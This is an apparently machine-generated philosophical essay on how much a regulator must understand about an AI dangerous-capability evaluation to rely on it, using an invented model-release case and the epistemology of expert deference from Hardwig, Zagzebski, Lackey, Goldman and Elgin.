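# How much a regulator must understand about an evaluation to rely on it legitimately

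## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on an evaluation?

Public authorities often base decisions on technical tests that their own staff did not run and could not repeat. A medicines agency reads reports of drug trials, a judge hears a forensic chemist, and a minister receives a laboratory's findings on a reactor part. An evaluation is a structured test or assessment of a product, system or company that ends in a reported finding. The evaluator is the person or body that carries it out and reports on it. The decision-maker is the regulator, minister or judge who must act on the report and answer for that action. How much the decision-maker must understand before acting on an evaluation is partly a question of knowledge, partly of law, and partly of what officials owe the public.

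### The release case

Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model, and a regulator can allow or delay the release. The model might help an attacker with little training break into the computers that run a power grid. An evaluator has tested for this and tells the regulator only that the model passed a test for dangerous capability, meaning that the evaluator did not find the capability. The regulator can still make a mistake, either by allowing a dangerous model or by delaying a harmless one that hospitals, firms and researchers would have used.

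Governments now face decisions much like the one in this invented case. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US administration had approved. When the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July, its officials had much more information than the single line in the invented case. The department's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had done further testing, and *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the agency's questions.

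*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. The law also tends to leave open what an evaluation must consist of. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) find little guidance in the Act on what that entails. A regulator told that a model "passed" therefore has no fixed definition to look up.

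If the regulator allows the release because of the one line, the regulator is relying on the finding, which means acting as if it were true without having established it firsthand. To defer is to believe an expert's conclusion because the expert holds it, rather than because one has followed the reasons. Reliance and deference often go together, but not always. A regulator who has read the whole test record and found the argument sound hardly defers, but still relies on the evaluator to have run the tests. A regulator required by statute to accept any pass may rely on a finding without believing it.

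Understanding means grasping the connection between evidence and conclusion well enough to say what would change the conclusion. It comes in degrees and always has a purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who requires that understanding be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and enable "nontrivial inference, argument, and perhaps action". Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that merely feeling that one understands does not count, and that what counts depends on the audience's goals and abilities. A regulator's goal is to decide about a release, so an account written for an engineer who wants to rebuild the test may contain more detail than the regulator needs and still not help with the decision.

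### From the test to the decision

Evaluators test a model, record the raw results, analyze them, draw a conclusion and write a summary before the regulator makes a decision. People make choices at every step, and each choice can remove something the regulator would have wanted to know.

An evaluator cannot try every attack on every grid, so it builds a set of practice break-ins and gives the model tools, instructions and a limit on time or computing. The results don't show what the model could do on other tasks or with better instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts in a test, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something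 dangerous. El Filali and Bedar mention that even a difference in how the input text is spaced can shift performance by a large margin.

Running a test produces logs, which record each attempt step by step. If the evaluator keeps only whether each attempt succeeded, the reasons for the failures are lost. The model may have lacked the skill, the instructions may have been ambiguous, or the software that runs the test may have broken down. If ambiguous instructions or broken software cause failures in a test of a useful skill, the product looks worse than it is, and the developer will complain. In a test for dangerous capability, the same faults produce a false pass, which nobody has an obvious reason to complain about. The probability that a test passes a dangerous system is its miss rate. Outcomes can also mislead about successes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*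 (2026) argues that an agent (an AI system that works through many steps with tools) can reach a correct result through harmful steps that an outcome score does not record.

The analysis turns these results into a score. Someone has to judge whether a half-finished break-in counts as a success, and if another AI model does the marking, its biases affect the score. Someone also has to decide how to combine repeated attempts. If the model breaks in once in a great many tries, its average is close to zero, but an attacker who can let it run all night cares about the one success. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue for this reason that a score is an inference, though it looks like a direct measurement. In their view, anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability must already have a theory of what being capable means. They also showed by experiment that reported performance can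 depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, which a regulator cannot see from the score alone.

A score alone does not show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. The test recorded only performance, so the evaluator needs an argument about elicitation to get from "it did not break in" to "it cannot break in". The evaluator also has to choose a pass mark, because the results don't determine one.

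A summary is any shortened account of an evaluation, from a one-word verdict to an executive summary. The summary in the release case omits which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, how close the model came to the pass mark and how confident the evaluator was. Some omissions are deliberate. Redaction removes material before some readers see a report, which can keep attack methods or trade secrets from spreading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) objects to single safety scores because they hide why a system received its score. It recommends a separate record of who conducted the evaluation, what access they had, whether anyone managed their conflicts of interest, and which materials outsiders can inspect.

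A regulator can misapply even a perfect summary of an evaluation. The developer may have changed the model since the test, or the finding may concern a related question rather than the one the regulator faces. The regulator needs to know what difference the release would make, which depends on what attackers can already do with the tools they have. Researchers call a test of this difference human uplift testing, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found it only twice in its sample.

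### Four things one might understand

A regulator who asks for more than the one line could be asking about the evaluator, how the test works, what its result means, or how the result bears on the decision. A person can understand one of these well and another not at all, although they are easily lumped together as "understanding the evaluation".

Engineers deal with how the evaluator built the practice break-ins, connected the model to its tools and scored the attempts. Most of us know very little about the inner workings of the instruments we use. People can read a thermometer correctly without knowing why the liquid expands, as long as they know it measures the temperature where it hangs and not across the street.

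That proviso is part of the result's meaning, which includes both what it shows and what it does not. In the release case, understanding that meaning would involve knowing that the pass covers one version of the model, with certain tools, on certain tasks, and that the test has some miss rate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has internal validity if the agents that score high really are capable and those that score low are not. It has external validity if the result carries over to real use. A pass could lack either kind, and the remedies differ, since repairing a broken practice task does not make the practice grid more like a real one.

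A regulator can judge whether to trust an evaluator by looking at its people and incentives, without knowing how the practice break-ins work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for deep expertise and independence from commercial and political influence, with safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between industry and audit roles. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is more awkward. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may test their models and in what form. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has some reason to be lenient.

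How the result bears on the decision is the part closest to the regulator's own job. The same finding can matter a great deal in one setting and little in another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* contrasts a system for criminal justice with one that recommends entertainment. In the release case, the regulator has, or ought to have, a decision threshold, which is the probability of harm above which delaying the release is better than allowing it. If the pass leaves the probability on the same side of that threshold, the test makes no difference to the decision, however well the evaluator ran it. The threshold depends on how bad an attack or a delay would be, and an expert in testing AI models has no special authority on those matters.

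Barrett and colleagues also list four objects, but divide them differently: the decision, the choice of this decision over its alternatives, the system in its surroundings, and the justification for thinking it safe. That justification is usually a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their list gives more attention to the decision. They observe that someone could understand the system, the safety argument and the decision as posed, and still fail by answering the wrong question. For example, a regulator who studies the passing result at length may never ask whether the system could be released to a small group of users instead.

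### Three senses of "legitimately"

Reliance on an evaluation can be legitimate because the regulator has good grounds to believe the finding, because the law permits the regulator to act on it, or because the regulator can answer for the decision to the people it affects. Reliance can meet one of these standards and fail another.

A regulator can lawfully rely on an evaluation without being justified in believing that the model is safe. Suppose a statute allows a model to be released if it passes a test at any registered laboratory, and registration requires only a fee and a form. A regulator that allows a release on this basis acts within the law. But if the regulator doesn't know what the test was or how often it misses problems, it has no good reason to think the model is safe.

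A regulator can be justified in believing that a model is dangerous and still have no lawful power to delay its release. If the model had failed, and the regulator had studied the logs and had excellent grounds for thinking it dangerous, a delay would still be unlawful unless a statute allowed it on that ground. A similar split appears in the American dispute of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical think tank piece, concedes that the action may have been legitimate in itself, but objects that the administration was taking control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubted that the export regulations suited the purpose, because in May 2025 the department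 had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The regulator's reliance can be justified and lawful, but not answerable. This happens if it has a clear statute and a thorough evaluation, but allows the release while keeping secret both its reasons and the standard the model had to meet. People who depend on the grid then cannot tell a careful decision from a favour to the developer. The US testing framework has drawn this complaint. The administration completed it in August 2026 without publishing it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the plaintiff's own website. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's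 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testing behind the framework may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check.

Scholars disagree about what answerability requires. For Lazar, those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough that reasonably competent members of the community can determine whether the power over them is legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. On this account, good performance does not create legitimacy, and people come to recognise power as rightful when they see rules, reasons they can follow and credible review of contested outcomes. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions, because the public may accept a bad decision that officials have explained charmingly, or reject a good one. "Answerable" is better understood in a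 sense close to Lazar's, as requiring reasons and a way to challenge decisions, whether or not the public is persuaded. Publishing the whole test record would not be enough. *Beyond transparency* argues that this kind of transparency about government algorithms leaves citizens dependent on experts, and that explanations should help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility.

### Two extreme answers

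It is doubtful that any regulator could understand all of an evaluation before relying on it. Requiring this is appealing because whoever answers for a decision should be able to give their own reasons for it. But Lazar notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page account of its risks, and that such a system has too many layers for any one person to understand fully. A regulator who had to understand everything before deciding could never allow a release, and permanent delay is also a decision that harms people. The requirement can even make the available reasons worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, argues that experts who must justify themselves to non-experts may invent reasons for the public because they expect people to misunderstand the real ones.

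At the other extreme, the regulator need only know whom to trust. We treat surgeons and structural engineers this way, mostly with good results, and a regulator who second-guesses a better-informed evaluator may well do worse than one who accepts the verdict. But a trustworthy evaluator may have answered a different question from the regulator's, and a regulator who relies only on trust would not notice. A defender of this view can reply that the regulator should ask the evaluator directly whether to allow the release. That would leave the evaluator to set the decision threshold, weighing blackouts against delay on behalf of people who never gave it that task, while the regulator would still be accountable for the result.

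Barrett and colleagues seek a middle position. They allow a decision-maker to defer on part of a case, provided that the grounds for deferring are stated and open to challenge, which they call warranted deference. They also distinguish gaps in understanding that affect the decision from those that do not. Their example of a harmless gap is not knowing how an evaluation works internally when only its result matters. In the release case, though, it is hard to tell in advance whether only the result matters. If the model failed its practice break-ins because the testing software kept crashing, the regulator needed to know that, and someone had to examine how the evaluation worked to find out.

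## Can it be rational to believe an expert whose reasons one cannot follow?

A regulator who defers to an evaluator believes something without having the evidence for it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such deference is often rational, and that insisting on judging for oneself can be irrational. If he is right, rational belief does not always require evidence of one's own.

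### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig starts by observing that each of us believes a great deal without evidence. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, though he had established neither himself. He could have investigated any one of his beliefs, but not all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

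Suppose that an expert has good evidence for a claim, and that a layperson has none but has good reasons to think the expert has carried out the inquiry needed to settle the matter. Hardwig concludes that the layperson then has a good reason to believe the claim. He admits that it is an odd sort of reason, because the layperson's evidence supports only the view that the expert knows the subject, not the claim itself. The case for the claim gets no stronger when the layperson hears of it. People can rely on one another in a chain, but someone at the end of it must have looked at the evidence.

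Hardwig then makes the layperson's position as weak as he can. This person has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. He thinks it can still be rational for this person to believe the expert, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society found out more.

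His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived particles called charmed particles. One author, William Bugg, told him how the team had worked. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places shared the analysis. They looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and ended up with 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the results might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

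No single author could vouch for the whole paper. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knows the result although no member does. One could reject both options by denying that the paper contains knowledge, but then most collaborative research wouldn't contain knowledge either. Scientists also defer to one another within their own fields, and rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

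Hardwig opposes the ideal that rational people hold on to their independent judgement. He finds it in Kant's maxim to "think for oneself" and behind Descartes's method of doubt. The ideal is attractive because someone who suspends their own judgement can't easily tell whether others are informing or misinforming them. But Hardwig calls it romantic, because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Linda Zagzebski (2014), however, in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, denies that the work of Descartes, Locke or Kant supports the ideal.

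Hardwig's argument shows that some deference must be rational, but a regulator might want more than that. Physicists can trust a measurement partly because other people are working on the same question, and Bugg expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years. If only one evaluator has access to a model, no other group can correct its mistakes. The layperson also needs good reasons to think that the expert has done the work, and it is hard for a non-expert to get them. A regulator that knows nothing about an evaluator doesn't gain such reasons from being told that a model "passed".

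### What to do with a private doubt

Suppose that the regulator in the release case has good reasons to trust the evaluator. The evaluator gave the model two hours for each practice break-in, but the regulator suspects that the model would have succeeded with a whole night. The evaluator disagrees.

Hardwig would have the regulator raise its objection and let the evaluator decide whether it is sound, because only someone with the training can tell. The layperson may have to accept that an objection is bad "even though it still seems good to him". Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has reasons to distrust the expert. The regulator could rationally refuse to defer if it learned that the evaluator was protecting a colleague or needed the developer's goodwill to get its next contract. Such suspicions matter less between fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

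Zagzebski takes a stricter view, extending the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. On her account, an authority's belief is a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that Raz lets people think about the excluded reasons as much as they like, provided that they don't act on them. The regulator could therefore still have the doubt about the long night but couldn't count the time limit against the pass.

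The main argument for this view appeals to track records. Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* quotes Raz's version of it. Someone who gives an authority's verdict extra weight, but still sometimes prefers their own, will match the authority's error rate when they follow it and keep their own worse rate when they don't. Suppose that, out of 100 models, the evaluator judges 90 correctly and the regulator, working alone, judges 70 correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 models, and the evaluator will be right about 27 of those. A regulator who always follows the evaluator gets 90 right. One who follows its own judgement in half of the disagreements, with no way of telling which half to choose, gets 80.

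Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats outdo people. A green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about three-quarters of the time, so if their guesses don't track the order of the flashes, they are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

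Lackey rejects the argument. She points out that someone could keep all their own reasons, follow the expert every time because the expert's word outweighs everything else, and do just as well. She adds that other policies would do better, such as following the expert except when what the expert says is highly doubtful. In the invented example, a regulator who overrules the evaluator about only five models, and is right about four of them, gets 93 right instead of 90. But the regulator is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, so acting on strong doubts helps only if they fall mostly on those seven. Lackey doesn't show that people's doubts are this reliable, and people are often wrong when they feel certain.

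Lackey's objection about absurd advice is harder to answer. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she agrees that the patient may then stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with other things they know. If the physician's word has replaced all of those, the patient has nothing to compare it with, and if it hasn't, the patient is still weighing evidence. Lackey also asks what happens to people who reject an authority after ignoring other evidence for years. An agency that dismissed its own engineers because the evaluator had always been right would be in that position after the evaluator's first serious mistake.

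Lackey therefore thinks of an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. Jurors treat experts this way when they hear one from each side and must reach their own verdict. Hardwig's layperson seems to be a problem for her view, since someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue has nothing to weigh against a forensic scientist's opinion. She answers that evidence of the scientist's reliability counts too, and may be so strong that deference is nearly guaranteed.

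On Lackey's view, the regulator should ask why more time wouldn't help. Its doubt should shrink if the evaluator explains that the model got stuck within ten minutes in every attempt and then kept repeating the same failed command, but stay roughly unchanged if the evaluator only repeats that it is the expert.

For a regulator, Lackey's view seems better, because nobody has a reason to ask a question if the doubt behind it cannot count for anything. But Raz's arithmetic still applies, and a regulator that often overrules a good evaluator on technical points is probably making its decisions worse. The evaluator's opinion deserves great weight on technical questions, such as whether the model would do better with a whole night, but not necessarily on whether attackers would have that long, which is a question about attackers rather than the test.

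### Knowing that and understanding why

A regulator who trusts the right evaluator for good reasons may know that the model cannot break into the grid without knowing why. Catherine Elgin, whom Barrett and colleagues quote on this subject, describes understanding in *Models in Scientific Understanding* as a connected network of commitments, so a person cannot understand a topic just by knowing one fact in isolation.

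Elgin argues that the network may contain statements that are not strictly true. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) she discusses the simple gas law

pV = nRT,

which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The law ignores the forces between molecules, although every molecule attracts every other. Physicists have a more accurate equation,

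pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

where N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, and the terms after the 1 correct for those forces. They can make it as precise as they like by adding terms. At low pressure the corrections hardly matter, and Elgin thinks that including them does harm, because readers will assume that they are there for a reason and may lose sight of the simple relation. The simple law is then "true enough", a phrase she took as the title of a book. In *True Enough* (2017) she denies that such devices are mere heuristics and calls them central to the understanding that science gives.

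A simplification that serves one purpose can mislead when used for another. An economist studying the whole car market can treat buyers as perfectly rational, because their individual quirks cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't make that assumption, because it leaves out what she is studying. Elgin concludes that people who use a model must know what it assumes, and which inferences it supports and which it blocks.

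Elgin's larger thesis, that understanding can include falsehoods, is controversial. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review in *Mind*, argues that her main argument for it fails. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* offers a milder reading, in which the falsehoods are only tools for reaching an understanding. A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it needs to know where a simplification stops working whichever side is right.

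"This model cannot break into a power grid" is a simplification too. It may be true enough if the likely attackers are amateurs who spend an evening trying, but badly wrong if they are a group that can run the model for weeks. A regulator who has only the sentence cannot tell whether it holds in the case at hand.

Some philosophers think that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. If they are right, an evaluator cannot give a regulator the understanding it lacks just by telling it more. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, assumes that nobody comes to understand something merely by being told why it is so, though a teacher can help by drawing attention to the right things. Zagzebski similarly thinks that other people can help someone gain moral understanding but cannot pass it on.

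Suppose the evaluator says that the model failed because it kept losing track of which computers it had already entered. The regulator can memorise and repeat this without understanding it. To understand it, the regulator has to see that an attacker who kept a list of those computers for the model might succeed. Someone who knows a little about such attacks will see this at once. Someone else may not, and if the evaluator spells it out, may just memorise that too. The claim about testimony is therefore right about bare telling, but it is weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator who gives reasons and answers questions can provide most of what the regulator needs to understand the failure. The regulator still has to grasp how those reasons explain it.

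Even if the evaluator is always available, a regulator needs some understanding of the evaluation to know what to ask and when. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max gets the right answer immediately whenever he asks a mathematical question, but he still has to know what to ask. Suppose a model passes an evaluation because its poor memory makes it fail the test tasks, and the developer improves its memory a month after release. A regulator who understood why the model had passed would call the evaluator that day, but one who knew only the result would see no reason to call.

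When deciding on a release, a regulator can take the evaluator's word that the tested version failed at the tasks it was given. But it needs to understand what that finding depends on, because circumstances will change after the decision and nobody can list every change in advance. It doesn't need to understand how the practice break-ins work as well as the evaluator does, as long as it can recognise which changes mean it should consult the evaluator again.

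### From private belief to official action

The philosophers in this debate mostly have in mind a person who is deciding what to believe and who will suffer much of the harm from being wrong. A regulator is deciding how to act, and its mistakes harm people who never chose the evaluator. Some of the philosophers' arguments are stronger when applied to a regulator, and others fail.

Hardwig's point about limited time and training applies to agencies as much as to people. The case for deferring on technical questions may even be stronger for officials. The philosopher Mark McBride quotes Raz's condition that authority covers only matters where it is better to "conform to reason than to decide for oneself". Private people sometimes care more about making up their own minds than about being right. Officials are hardly entitled to that preference, since the people who depend on the grid gain nothing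 from the regulator's intellectual independence.

The argument from track records needs revising because it treats all mistakes alike. Two evaluators might each misjudge 10 models in 100, one by passing ten dangerous models and the other by failing ten harmless ones. A regulator that fears blackouts more than delays has much better grounds to accept a pass from the second. For official purposes, an evaluator's record should show which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

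Such a record may be hard to get. Raz holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises his theory on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Grundmann's example of the mathematician Ramanujan shows why a record matters. Ramanujan found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs, and Grundmann thinks laypeople should defer to someone so reliable, even if he has no understanding to offer. An evaluator that could explain nothing might deserve belief for the same reason. But other mathematicians could check Ramanujan's solutions without hurting anyone, whereas no government would release dangerous models to find out how often an evaluator's passes are wrong. A regulator therefore has to rely more on the evaluator's reasons.

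Private believers can also suspend judgement in a way that officials cannot. Zagzebski reports an objection from the philosopher Arnon Keren that an investor can only sell or not sell, while a believer has this third option. She replies that an expert can also call a question inconclusive, and that one does best to follow the expert then too. A regulator is closer to the investor. It can suspend its belief about the model, but in the meantime people either have the model or they don't. If they don't, a hospital that would have used it has to wait.

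Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that trusting someone means seeing a reason not to take certain precautions. For example, parents who fill the house with hidden cameras do not trust the babysitter. If Keren is right, a regulator should often rely on an evaluator without fully trusting it. Parents may accept a risk to their own household, but a regulator takes risks on behalf of other people, so it has reason to protect them with precautions such as a second test or an unannounced inspection.

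Keren also notes that a government can create a duty to drive on the left where none existed, but an expert who has no good reason to believe a claim cannot give others one by asserting it. So a statute can require a regulator to accept any passing result without giving the regulator a reason to believe that result.

McMyler draws on Zagzebski's idea that a speaker who tells someone something takes on part of the responsibility for the listener's belief, which a thermometer cannot do. The evaluator can answer for its finding in this way, but it can't relieve the regulator of responsibility towards people who did not take anyone's word. Hardwig saw this difficulty and ended his paper by warning that dependence on experts threatens responsibility, equality and democracy, but he left the subject for another occasion.

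Lackey's example of a cancer doctor comes closest to the regulator's situation. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. She learned this from a very competent colleague, who reviewed the scans on her day off and had time to pass on only the diagnosis. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know that Derek has cancer, but thinks she should not flatly assert it, because an expert who gives a judgement must be able to answer questions about it. A regulator is not an expert in testing AI models, and few people would expect it to explain the practice break-ins. But once it announces that the release can go ahead, people who depend on the grid may ask what the evaluator tested, how sure it was, and what would make the regulator change its mind. If the regulator has only the one line, it can't answer these questions, even if the line is true.

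## How can a non-expert tell which evaluator to rely on?

A regulator that receives two contradictory reports cannot defer to both. Suppose two laboratories, Ashdown and Birch, have tested the model in the release case. Ashdown raises an alarm because the model broke into the laboratory's practice grid in 3 of 40 attempts. Birch passes the model because it saw no break-ins on a different practice grid, which it built itself. Birch says Ashdown left out protections that real grids have, and Ashdown says Birch gave the model too little time.

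Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a layperson could choose between rival experts without first becoming one. Hardwig had written that trust in experts is at least partly blind. Goldman thought this too gloomy, and he named five sources of evidence a layperson might use: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, experts' appraisals of other experts (including degrees and accreditation), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that he did not explain how to combine them. That matters when Ashdown does better on one source and Birch on another.

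### Following an argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes following an argument from judging how well someone argues. Following an argument means having grounds to accept its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. A layperson can seldom do this, because only someone trained in the field can check many of the premises, which Goldman calls esoteric. But a layperson may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other answers none. The best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, which makes that expert's conclusion more likely to be true.

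The regulator can ask companies that run power grids whether real grids have the protections that Ashdown left out, and it doesn't need to know anything about AI to do so. It can't judge for itself whether Birch allowed enough time, but it can see whether Birch ever replied to the complaint about time, and whether Ashdown added the missing protections and ran the test again.

Judging experts by how they argue is risky. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching, and he cites the legal philosopher Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to always come across better than a genuine expert, unless the expert also debates well. Unlike the audience at a debate, a regulator can partly guard against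 this by putting the same objections to both laboratories in writing and giving them a month to reply. Quickness and charm then matter little, although a laboratory with more staff may still write a more convincing reply.

### When a second opinion counts

Before acting on an alarm, a regulator may want to know whether another laboratory agrees. That agreement is stronger evidence if the laboratories' errors are independent, meaning that an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

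Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. Ashdown raises an alarm about half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. An alarm is therefore five times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. This gives 50 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a model with one alarm has a 36 percent chance of being dangerous (50 out of 140).

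If Birch is equally good and its errors are independent of Ashdown's, it will also raise an alarm on half of the 50 dangerous models and a tenth of the 90 harmless ones. That makes 25 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones with two alarms, so a model with two alarms has a 74 percent chance of being dangerous. If Birch just repeats Ashdown's verdicts, all 140 models get a second alarm and the chance stays at 36 percent.

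| What the regulator hears | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| Two alarms, one a mere repetition | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Alarm from Ashdown, pass from Birch, independent errors | 25 | 81 | 24% |

The last row shows the situation a regulator actually faces, in which two equally good laboratories disagree. The chance of danger more than doubles from the original 10 percent, because both laboratories miss half of all dangerous models, which makes a pass weak evidence of safety. If they caught 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the harmless ones, an alarm would still be five times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, but the same disagreement would leave only a 6 percent chance of danger. A regulator therefore needs some idea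 of the miss rates to tell whether a disagreement raises or lowers the chance of danger.

Goldman derives the general result from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let H mean that the model is dangerous, and let A and B be the alarms from Ashdown and Birch. The weight of the two alarms together is

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not H)].

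The first bracket is the weight of Ashdown's alarm alone, which is 5 in the example. The second is the weight Birch's alarm adds once the regulator has heard from Ashdown. If their errors are independent, it is also 5. If Birch follows Ashdown blindly, it will raise the second alarm whether or not the model is dangerous, so the bracket is 1 and Birch adds nothing. The bracket is still 1 (0.8/0.8) if Birch repeats only 80 percent of Ashdown's alarms and is no more likely to repeat the correct ones than the false ones.

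Goldman concludes that laypeople can't simply count experts, because a small group may be more reliable and more independent than a large one. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should assume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, since experts in the same field have very often learned from the same people.

Laboratories can share errors even if neither copies the other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions have in effect given one opinion. Barnett's test is whether someone who knew one opinion could have predicted the other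 with certainty. If Ashdown and Birch had given the model the same published set of break-ins with the same instructions, the regulator could nearly have predicted one result from the other and would have learned little from the second.

Real laboratories will often share some sources of error and not others. Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describes two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its claim. Their agreement is worth more than one opinion because each assessed the book with their own expertise. Similarly, two laboratories may use the same practice grid but check the results separately. If, after Ashdown's alarm, Birch's were only twice as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the chance of danger given both alarms would be 53 percent.

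In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) rejects the general principle that an opinion which depends entirely on another adds nothing to it. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for the principle needs an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples, which include a guru with slavish followers, are unconvincing. Coady defends, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold.

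Lackey argues that a copied opinion can still count as evidence if the person copying it thought critically about the source. Barnett illustrates this with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His copying is then some evidence that Beth is reliable, and so that her answer is right. A second regulator that inspected Ashdown's laboratory before endorsing its alarm would be in Chad's position. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because a body that inspects before it endorses is more likely to endorse a correct alarm than a false one. The figure of 36 percent holds only for a body that would have repeated the alarm whether it was correct or false.

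Coady also thinks Goldman's principle points towards something true, and he uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. After a few similar choices, it becomes reasonable for people to follow them whatever their own evidence suggests, so the later choices provide no new evidence. If ten governments approve a model one after another, the tenth approval may provide very little evidence in the model's favour, even if every government acted sensibly.

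### Credentials and money

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because people who certify an expert are satisfied that the expert has mastered methods they themselves accept. A regulator can therefore use credentials to rule out a laboratory that nobody competent would vouch for, but they are less useful for choosing between Ashdown and Birch if both have them. If different bodies accredited the two laboratories, the regulator has to decide which body to trust, and Levy observes that this repeats the original problem. He adds that people on both sides of a lasting dispute tend to have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science.

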